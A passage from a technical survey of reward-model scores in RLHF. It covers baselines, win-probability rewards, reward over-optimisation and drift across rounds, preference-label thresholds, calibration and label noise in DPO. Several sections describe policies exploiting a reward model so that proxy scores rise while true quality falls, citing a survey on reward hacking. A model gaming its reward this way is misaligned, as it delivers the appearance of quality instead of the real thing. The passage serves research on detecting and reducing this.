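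GRPO's group mean rises as the policy improves, but the stored baseline in contrastive rewards stays fixed. Contrastive rewards therefore suit PPO with a single response per prompt, and the developer generates the extra samples only once. They don't rescale the scores, so closely spaced scores still produce small advantages. They also don't remove format bias. If the stored responses are advertisements and the policy switches to technology articles, any bonus for articles remains in the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wei Shen and colleagues as showing that subtracting a baseline this way makes PPO training more robust, reduces variance, penalises uncertain rewards and encourages improvement over the baseline.

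Win-probability rewards replace a response's score with its average chance of beating the other responses in the group:

p(yᵢ) = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ( r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ) )

Offsets cancel because the formula uses only score gaps. Small gaps stay small, and very large ones level off, since a gap of 4 already implies a 98 percent preference and a gap of 8 adds less than 2 percentage points to that. The table shows the best response's advantage in each of the two groups of four responses under three methods.

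| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus group mean | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Score minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Win probability minus 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.41 |

Because win probabilities level off, the policy can gain only a limited amount from one extreme score. But any miscalibration in the reward model also affects the win probabilities. If longer training has stretched all the gaps between scores, most probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, and the reward will reflect little more than the order of the responses. Dividing the win probabilities by their standard deviation would bring back the original problem, since the best response in group 1 would again have an advantage of 1.41.

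The online version of DPO that Wu and colleagues tested uses win probabilities in a related way. The policy writes two responses, and the reward model marks the first as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Averaged over the random labels, the first update is proportional to this probability minus 0.5, so its relative size is 0.01 for a score gap of 0.04 and 0.48 for a gap of 4. The average update on a pair reaches zero when the policy's own log-odds, scaled by β, match the score gap, so the unit of the scores still determines how far the policy moves.

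Online DPO reached almost the same average reward as P3O on the dialogue data (−0.298 against −0.302), but with a higher KL divergence (12.0 against 9.8). GPT-4 preferred online DPO's responses to P3O's only 45.4 percent of the time. On summaries, online DPO drifted 25 percent further than P3O for the same reward. Prompt offsets affect neither method, so this difference must come from how they use the score gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO pulls the policy towards a final target without ensuring that each step gains as much reward as possible for its drift.

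## How scores drift over rounds of optimisation

A value function or a group mean adjusts scores at one point in training. But policy optimisation runs for thousands of updates, and many developers repeat it in rounds, collecting new preference labels and retraining the reward model each time. A score of 4 may therefore mean something different in the last round than in the first.

Three processes can change what a score means, and they are hard to tell apart on a chart of scores. The policy may start producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training pairs, so that scores rise but quality does not. A retrained reward model may have a new zero point and unit. The policy's responses to a prompt may also become so similar that noise accounts for most of the differences between their scores.

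### Rising scores from an unchanged reward model

Researchers need a second measure of quality to tell whether a rising score reflects rising quality. Collecting enough human judgments would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. This model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both reward models.

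The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline. The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for n up to 1,000, and it also held in tests up to n = 60,000.

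Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses. The score would return to its starting level at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion responses. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. If the proxy score in this example rises by one point for each unit of d, an extra proxy point is worth one point of gold score at the start, half a point at d = 1.25 and nothing at d = 2.5. Beyond that, a higher proxy score goes with a lower gold score. The value of a proxy point can therefore change while the reward model stays the same.

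Prompt offsets cannot explain the rise in the proxy score, because they cancel when the reward model and the prompts stay the same. They matter when researchers compare several reward models, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training pairs also reduced over-optimisation. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

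### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. The pattern also appears when the second measure is accuracy. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies GRPO on legal reasoning, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger test set of 320 examples, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and got 4 right that the original had got wrong.

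Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the highest attainable gold score depends on the number of preference pairs, M. In their theory, the qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy can be at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. If p is 1, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the limit set by the data by only 24 percent.

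Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, and one based on log M explained 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The sharply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. They also used the gold model to locate each peak, which a developer who relies on human labels could not do.

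Held-out accuracy may give little warning of the decline. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses a proxy that ranks responses correctly except for the best c percent, whose order it reverses. The policy's win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. If c is 10, the proxy misorders only 1 percent of randomly drawn pairs, because both responses have to be in the top tenth. Yet the response it scores highest is only at the 90th percentile of true quality.

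*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes over-optimisation to training the reward model on the starting policy's responses and then using it to score a later policy's responses. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the weights that best fit the starting policy's responses are generally not the best for the later policy's. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses does not remove this error.

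Their method retrains the reward model between stages on the original labels, giving a pair more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write those two responses. With a 1-billion-parameter policy that writes summaries, three stages achieved a win rate of 73.6 percent against reference summaries, compared with 62.9 percent for ordinary PPO, as judged by a gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate was 70.4 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for ordinary PPO.

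The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement, because the method also computes the KL penalty against the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of the time, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5 percent, and the full method won 71.7 percent. The weights were also very mild, since the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which would turn even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1.

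### A retrained reward model has a new scale

When Ackermann and colleagues switched to a retrained reward model, they discarded PPO's value function because its predictions were no longer useful. They also found that retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than after every 25,000 or 50,000, and they suspect this is because a new value function is inaccurate at first. Changed offsets would add to this inaccuracy, since a value function has to learn the offset of every prompt. But it also has to learn any real improvements in the reward model, and the experiment does not show how much of the inaccuracy comes from each.

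Changing score scales have been a problem since reward models were first used with language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) retrained the reward model 19 times during a single run. Each time, they attached a new, randomly initialised scoring head to the original language model and trained on all the labels collected so far. To keep the scale consistent, they normalised the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model.

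Other parts of their reward relied on this scale. Summaries without a line break in the required place received a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the original model's average. If a retrained model had given ordinary summaries an average of −5, a score of −1 would have rewarded the missing line break. The effect of the KL coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward.

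Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a simpler adjustment. After training each reward model, they shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A policy with an average score above 0 therefore scored higher than those summaries on average. The shift sets the zero point of the scores but not their unit.

Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation sets a unit, but it uses the variance of scores pooled across prompts, which includes the prompt offsets. If the variance is 1 within prompts and 1 between them, the total is 2 and a score gap of 1 becomes 0.71 after normalisation. If the next reward model has the same score gaps but a between-prompt variance of 3, the total is 4 and a gap of 1 becomes 0.5. With an unchanged coefficient, the KL penalty is then 41 percent stronger relative to the score gaps, although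 the two reward models have the same preferences.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes another option, which is to normalise rewards using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. This keeps the size of the rewards stable, but their average is 0 at every step, so it cannot show whether the policy has improved, whereas an average normalised using fixed reference responses can.

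### Linking two scales through anchor responses

A developer can also convert new scores to the old scale by scoring the same responses with both reward models. Suppose two of these anchor responses scored 0 and 2 under the old model and score 3 and 7 under the new one. A gap of 2 has become a gap of 4, so the unit has changed by a factor of 2, and the old zero is now at 3. The conversion is

old score = (new score − 3) / 2

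A new score of 6 corresponds to 1.5 on the old scale, so a filter that kept responses scoring above 1.5 would now need a threshold of 6. Thresholds for preference labelling can become outdated in the same way.

This conversion assumes that the zero point moved by the same amount on every prompt. Suppose the new scores are instead

new score = 2 × old score + D(x)

where D(x) is 3 on prompt A, which supplied the anchors, and −1 on prompt B. A response to B that used to score 1.5 now scores 2. The conversion gives it an old score of −0.5, which is 2 points too low.

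Fitting one line through anchors from hundreds of prompts can recover the average of D(x), but the converted score for a response to prompt x is still off by half the difference between D(x) and that average. Score gaps within a prompt convert correctly because D(x) cancels. A single line can therefore restore a gap threshold for preference labelling if the unit changed equally on every prompt, but it cannot restore a threshold for pooled selection.

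Each prompt needs its own anchors. If the relationship between old and new scores is linear, two anchors per prompt are enough to estimate the changes in offset and unit, and one is enough if the change of unit is already known. Noise in an anchor's scores affects every converted score on that prompt, so averaging over several anchors is safer. The stored responses that contrastive rewards use as a baseline could serve as anchors. The developer has to score them again after retraining, because subtracting an old average from a new score would leave the change in offset in the reward.

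Even if each prompt's scores are linked perfectly between rounds, this only restores the old offsets, which were also arbitrary. Scores from two rounds can then be compared on the same prompt, but still not across different prompts.

A link can also undo real improvements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores. If the anchors contained apologies and new labels corrected this error, the anchors' scores would rightly fall, but the link would then raise the converted scores of all other responses to compensate. The paper's remedy is to update the reward model during training with hidden states from the policy. Those hidden states change as the policy learns, so the same response can receive different scores at different steps, and a developer would have to rescore any anchors throughout training.

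### Shrinking differences and constant noise

Score gaps can also drift even when the reward model and its average accuracy on familiar data stay the same. Reinforcement learning can make a policy's responses more alike, as it did in Li and colleagues' GRPO experiment. If the responses also become closer in quality, the same amount of noise has a larger effect on their ranking.

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If true quality X is also normally distributed and Z is the noise, the share of score variance that is real is

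Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

Gao and colleagues show that this share also gives the expected quality of a high-scoring response. If the share is 0.92, a response that scores one point above average has an expected quality 0.92 points above average.

In the table, the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.3 while the spread of true quality among responses to one prompt shrinks. The other columns follow from assuming normal distributions.

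| Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of scores | Share of score variance that is real | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 92% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 74% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 31% | 69% |

The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses falls from 91 to 69 percent, although the reward model has not changed. GRPO hides the change because it divides by the standard deviation. This stretches the scores in the last row to the same spread as those in the first, which makes the noise 2.9 times as large.

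In this simple model, a higher score still means higher expected quality. Shrinking differences can almost stop improvement, but they cannot make average quality fall. Gao and colleagues conclude from this that simple noise cannot explain the falling gold scores in their experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

The calculation may exaggerate the problem because similar responses probably share some of their errors, which cancel when their scores are compared. If the errors of two responses have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the error that doesn't cancel falls from 0.09 to 0.009, and the real share in the last row is 82 percent instead of 31. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less as RLHF proceeds. Shrinking differences between responses could explain this, but so could responses that are unfamiliar to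 the reward models.

### Over-optimisation across four rounds

Collecting labels on the current policy's responses should reduce errors on those responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much it would help. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score rises by

β d log k

compared with a single round. Two rounds give a gain of 0.69βd, and the third and fourth add 0.41βd and 0.29βd. The part of the formula with α, which includes the effect of simple noise, does not change.

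Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model supplied preference labels, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They compared three design choices and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

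| Choice | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | newest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds combined | combining all rounds worked best |
| Reward model | newest; mean score of all; lowest score of all; averaged weights | little difference at 70 million parameters; the mean and lowest score improved most at 160 million |
| Starting policy | original fine-tuned policy; newest policy; a mixture of earlier policies' weights | the original policy was the most robust |

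When the researchers combined all the data and restarted from the original policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence however they combined the data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

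Part of this improvement came from extra data, since the combined set grew from 1,000 pairs to 4,000. But the proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also did better than those from the first round, so labels on newer responses helped even without a larger dataset. The plateau fits both the diminishing gains that Gao and colleagues predicted and the slow growth with M that Aouad and colleagues found. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

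It is also not a direct test of the prediction. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the least successful starting point. Policies that over-optimised early did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that has learned to exploit an earlier one, particularly if the policy's responses have lost variety.

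Wolf and colleagues used the lowest score among reward models from different rounds as the reward, so it depended on each model's offsets, as it does in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but a model with wider gaps between its scores still has more influence.

### Measuring the drift itself

None of these studies reports how far the offset or unit of individual prompts moved between rounds. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. adjusted for a changing scale without reporting how much it had changed. Ackermann et al. observed that an old value function was no longer useful, which is only indirect evidence of drift.

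Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. But they first rescaled each reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which removes any shift or change of unit that all prompts share. The statistic also compares the two sets of scores as a whole, without matching scores for the same response, so the overall distribution could stay the same if one prompt's offset rose and another's fell.

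A direct measurement would need no new human labels. Researchers could keep several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with the reward model from every round, and fit a separate line for each prompt:

new score = s(x) × old score + D(x)

Variation in D(x) across prompts would show how unevenly the offsets had moved, and variation in s(x) would show the same for the units. Retraining the first reward model on its original data with several seeds would show how much of this movement occurs without new data.

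## What goes wrong when scores are turned into preference labels

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each response as the policy generates it. Preference labelling instead stores the reward model's labels in a dataset, and the policy later trains on them as though people had made them. Iterative DPO repeats this every round. The latest policy generates new responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trained on those labels becomes the frozen copy for the next round.

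### One round of labelling

A typical round starts with several responses to each prompt. The developer scores them and pairs the highest-scoring response, marked as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, marked as rejected. Many recipes then discard some pairs based on the gap between the two scores or the score of the rejected response. The table shows two prompts going through such a round.

| | Recipe question | Inequality proof |
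|---|---|---|
| Scores of the four responses | 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.4, −0.6, −1.5, −2.6 |
| Gap between best and worst | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Passes a minimum gap of 1.5 | no | yes |
| Passes a minimum rejected score of 0 | yes | no |
| Hard label | 100% | 100% |
| Soft label, σ(gap) | 77% | 95% |
| Regression target | 1.2 | 3.0 |

To choose the two responses, the scores only need to be in the right order within each prompt. The minimum gap requires scores to have the same unit across prompts, and the minimum rejected score requires them to have the same zero point. If the annotators had been more consistent, the gap between the recipes might have been 2.4, which would have passed the minimum gap. Adding 3 to the proof scores would let the proof pair pass the minimum rejected score.

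The effect of a gap threshold also depends on the number of responses sampled per prompt. If scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between best and worst is 2.1 standard deviations for four responses and about 4.7 for 64. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same policy and reward model would give an expected gap of 1.0 for four responses and 2.3 for 64.

The surviving pairs then go into training. Let the policy's implicit gap be

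u = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

where π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen copy and y₁ is the higher-scored response. If p is the label's probability that y₁ is preferred, the DPO loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

A hard label sets p to 1 regardless of the size of the score gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.04 gets the same label as one with a gap of 4.

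A soft label sets p to σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward model's gap, and the loss is then lowest at u = Δ. Reward-gap distillation minimises (u − Δ)², which is also lowest at u = Δ. Both methods require one point of reward to equal one unit of log-odds on every prompt, a stricter requirement than a threshold has. If every gap were twice as large as it should be, a developer could double the threshold and keep the same pairs, but a soft label that should be 73 percent would be 88 percent.

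Soft labels limit the influence of extreme scores, but in distillation a few pairs with exaggerated gaps can dominate training. If the policy's gap u is 4 and the reward model's is 8, the gradient with respect to u has size 0.018 with a soft label and 8 with the squared error used in distillation.

### Filtering prompts by the rejected response

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, use the rejected response to judge the prompt. They reason that an unclear prompt leads to poor responses, which also differ widely because each rests on a different guess about what the user wants. They therefore keep a prompt if its rejected response scores high enough and is long enough, and if the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is small enough.

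In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user requests, and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the responses with ArmoRM and used DPO to train the policy on the best and worst of each set. They tried cutoffs such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure. They report improvements over training on unfiltered prompts of 9.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, 8.7 percent on ArenaHard and 9.9 percent on WildBench.

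These gains are good evidence for the filter as a whole, but weaker evidence that a Bradley–Terry model's scores have a usable zero point. ArmoRM learned largely from absolute ratings, not only from pairs. Yu and colleagues also tested the filter with human ratings from HelpSteer2 and with a language model that graded responses from 0 to 10. All of these sources rate single responses, so their scores have a common reference point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that discriminative reward models give no trusted threshold for separating good responses from bad ones.

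Percentile cutoffs correct for score shifts that are the same for every prompt, but not for shifts that affect only some prompts. If a new reward model scores everything 5 points higher, the 50th percentile also rises by 5 and the filter keeps the same prompts. If only the scores for medical questions fall by 5, the filter discards more medical questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that responses to long prompts receive unduly low scores, so setting a minimum score for rejected responses would also remove too many long prompts.

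### Large gaps or small gaps

R.I.P. favours small gaps, but much of the newer evidence supports large ones. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. They compared pairs with large and small gaps for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO. Large gaps consistently worked better, particularly for smaller base models, even when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

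*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same ordering for image generation. A reward model scored the images for each prompt, and each set of four images gave six pairs. DPO learned fastest and reached the best result when trained on the pairs with the largest score gaps. It did worst with the smallest-gap pairs, and using all six pairs gave results in between.

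These results are compatible with R.I.P. because the two methods compare different things. The image experiment chose among pairs from one prompt, so differences in unit between prompts could not affect the choice. R.I.P. also starts with the largest gap on each prompt, by pairing the best of 64 responses with the worst. It then compares those gaps across prompts and discards the prompts with the widest ones. A large gap can be useful when it separates a good response from a bad one, but an unusually large gap across 64 samples can indicate a confusing prompt, or just one with a different unit.

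Researchers also disagree because they use "gap" for two quantities. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small implicit gaps, which depend on how the policy's probabilities differ from the frozen copy's. For a hard label, the DPO gradient is proportional to σ(−u), where u is the implicit gap. This weight is 0.5 when u is 0 and 0.018 when u is 4, so the policy can still learn a lot from a pair with a small implicit gap. But a mislabelled pair can have a negative implicit gap, and at −4 its weight is 0.98. The paper calls negative gaps undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference.

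An external reward model's gap instead indicates how reliable the label is. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all true gaps are equally likely before scoring. The reward model misorders 32 percent of pairs with an observed gap of 0.2, but only 1 percent of those with an observed gap of 1. A developer would ideally choose pairs with a large external gap and a small implicit gap, because their labels are reliable and the policy has yet to learn them.

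Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two gaps often lead to contradictory assessments of the same data. They propose combining the gaps by measuring how far the policy's implicit gap is from the external one. Subtracting one gap from the other assumes that they share a unit. If the reward model's unit differs between poems and proofs, the measure will favour whichever subject has the wider external gaps.

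*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO can converge faster on pairs for which the reward scores and the policy's probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction. This result appears to support the opposite recommendation for the policy, but the theorem compares upper bounds on optimisation speed. Fast convergence on pairs the policy already orders correctly does not imply a better final policy.

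The policy's ability matters too. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, find that examples too difficult for the model's capacity hinder alignment. This fits Wibisono and colleagues' finding that easy pairs helped smaller models more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, suggest that the best gap shrinks during training. Their method uses no reward model. It prompts the policy for a response worth 10 out of 10 and a worse one, and raises the worse one's target score from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third.

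Their best policy won 34.5 percent of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, but this win rate does not isolate the benefit of narrowing the gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the first request should produce better responses on average. An individual pair can still be in the wrong order, probably more often when the requests differ by only one point.

Discarding too many pairs can also hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses against a list of requirements for each prompt. When it discarded 20 or 40 percent of pairs, the choice of filtering method had almost no effect. When it discarded the 90 percent with the smallest score differences, performance fell sharply on two benchmarks. The paper concludes that some harder pairs are useful, but the decline could also be due to having one-tenth as much data.

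Some evidence also supports intermediate gaps. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yasunaga and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked well compared with pairing it with the worst. A random response usually scores between the extremes, so this choice reduces the gap without a numerical threshold.

No single threshold suits every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose gap exceeds a cutoff ξ, and it computes the gaps from the policy's probabilities. Covering the same fraction of pairs required substantially different values of ξ on different datasets. Raising the covered fraction to 99.9 percent sharply degraded performance and led to repetitive text on a dataset with small gaps. Lowering it to 95 percent weakened performance on a dataset with large gaps.

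Together, these results support choosing two responses with clearly different scores for each prompt more strongly than they support any rule about which prompts' score gaps are too large or too small.

### Right on average and wrong in both groups

Suppose a reward model gives a score gap of 1.39 to every pair in two equally large groups, which implies that people prefer the higher-scored response 80 percent of the time. The actual rate is 95 percent in the first group and 65 percent in the second. The average is 80 percent, so the expected calibration error is zero when a developer measures both groups together, but it is 15 points within each group.

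| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Soft label | 80% | 80% |
| Actual preference | 95% | 65% |
| Correct gap | 2.94 | 0.62 |

A common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by a constant T chosen on held-out labels. Here the best single value is T = 1, which leaves every gap unchanged. A larger T would improve the second group's labels and make the first group's worse, and a smaller T would do the reverse. More flexible formulas have the same problem if the gap is their only input, because they must convert a gap of 1.39 to the same probability in both groups. The right temperatures are 0.47 for the first group and 2.24 for the second, but using them requires knowing which group a pair belongs to.

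*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with weather forecasts. Two different forecasts, issued equally often, both give a 30 percent chance of rain. If it rains 20 percent of the time after the first and 40 percent of the time after the second, the rain predictions are calibrated overall even though neither forecast is right.

### What the measured calibration errors cover

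Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives each model four candidate responses per prompt. They converted the scores into a probability that each response is the best:

P(i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first response has a 61 percent chance of being the best. These probabilities were compared with how often the benchmark marks the highest-scoring response as best. The comparison excluded the benchmark's Ties category because that category does not have this form.

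Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied by category. The models' ranking by calibration was closest to their ranking by benchmark score in Safety and in Focus, which tests whether responses address the question. The two rankings differed most in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in these last two categories can make a whole response fail, so a model's confidence is a weaker indicator of correctness there. These correlations do not show whether 80 percent confidence means the same thing for a safety prompt as for a mathematics problem.

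The test also differs from preference labelling in that it involves picking the best of four responses rather than the better of two. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on one of these kinds of prediction does not, in general, guarantee calibration on the other.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty and measures their calibration directly on pairs. Its calibration charts cover models built on Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, these models had expected calibration errors below 0.1. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident in their more decisive predictions. The main results give no breakdown by prompt type.

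An error of 0.1 can matter for soft labels. A label of 80 percent implies a score gap of 1.39, but the correct gap is 0.85 if the label should be 70 percent and 2.20 if it should be 90 percent. Even when the average error is below 0.1, errors in particular groups can be much larger.

Both benchmarks record one verdict per comparison instead of the share of people who prefer each response, which changes what good calibration means. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first response in every pair, and the benchmark always marks the majority's choice as correct. A reward model that correctly predicts the 80 percent share would pick the correct response every time, so it would look underconfident by 20 points. Widening the gaps between its scores would improve its measured calibration but make its soft labels less accurate estimates of human preference.

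Calibration can also vary a lot between reward models that are equally good at selecting responses. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a software problem. Each model's score is its probability of answering "yes", and the training labels come from running software tests. The table shows results for different ratios of successful to failed attempts in the training data. Best-of-32 is the share of problems solved when the reward model picks one of 32 attempts.

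| Successful : failed | Calibration error, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Best-of-32 | Calibration error, Qwen3-Coder-Max | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Best-of-32 results barely changed, but calibration error more than quadrupled for both policies. Calibration was also worse on the stronger policy's attempts in every row, so calibration measured on one policy does not apply to another.

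A shared shift in the scores may explain part of this. Changing the training data from two successes per failure to eight failures per success lowers the log-odds of success by 2.8. If this lowered all of a model's predictions equally, it would change their calibration but not their order. Such a shift would cancel in a score gap, so these results are more relevant to minimum scores for accepting single responses than to soft labels on pairs.

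In an earlier comparison, two of Shum and colleagues' reward models improved best-of-n selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percent. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with one model as the reward, but became unstable and collapsed with the other, which had about three times the calibration error. The second model was also worse at separating successful from failed attempts across the whole dataset, so they cannot attribute the collapse to calibration alone.

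### How a wrong probability changes the policy

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what label errors do to DPO. Let η be the true probability that people prefer the first response in a pair, and q the probability that the training label favours it. With correct labels, the loss is lowest when the implicit gap is

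u = log( η / (1 − η) )

With noisy labels, the optimum moves to

u = log( q / (1 − q) )

In the two groups above, soft labels set q to 0.8, so DPO trains the policy toward an implicit gap of 1.39 on every pair. The correct targets are 2.94 for the first group and 0.62 for the second. Dividing a target by β gives the required change in the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, a target of 1.39 means raising the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of about a million. The correct factor is about 6 trillion in the first group and about 490 in the second.

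These factors look extreme because they apply to whole responses. If the two responses contain 200 tokens between them, a factor of a million amounts to a change of about 7 percent per token. Training usually stops before the policy reaches these targets, but the error still affects the direction of the update. Once the implicit gap in the second group passes 0.62, the soft labels keep increasing it when correct labels would reduce it.

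Hard labels are worse for the second group. The reward model marks the higher-scored response as preferred, so the label treats the preference as certain even though 35 percent of people disagree. In the first group, 95 percent of people prefer the higher-scored response, so the hard label (100 percent) is closer to the truth than the soft one (80 percent). The better type of label can therefore differ between groups.

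Random errors have a simpler effect. If each label has probability ε₀ of flipping when people prefer the first response and ε₁ when they prefer the second, then

q = (1 − ε₀) η + ε₁ (1 − η)

Suppose both rates are 10 percent. A true preference of 95 percent becomes 86 percent in the labels, and the target gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. A true preference of 65 percent becomes 62 percent, and the target gap falls from 0.62 to 0.49. The policy learns both preferences in the right direction but too weakly.

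A reward model's errors are less even. If it tends to penalise hedging, it will reverse labels mainly when the better response hedges. Suppose people prefer a hedged answer 55 percent of the time, and the reward model reverses 30 percent of those labels but only 5 percent of the labels that favour the direct answer. Then q, the share of labels favouring the hedged answer, is 41 percent, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the direct answer.

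Several methods try to account for label noise. One, which Qu and colleagues call cDPO, softens hard labels using an estimated noise rate. If the rate is 20 percent, it gives every pair a label of 80 percent, including the pairs in both groups above, so it has the same weakness as a global temperature. Another method, ROPO, gives uncertain pairs less influence and alternates between training and filtering.

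Qu and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for each pair. If labels for the first response have weight g⁺ and labels for the second have weight g⁻, the optimum becomes

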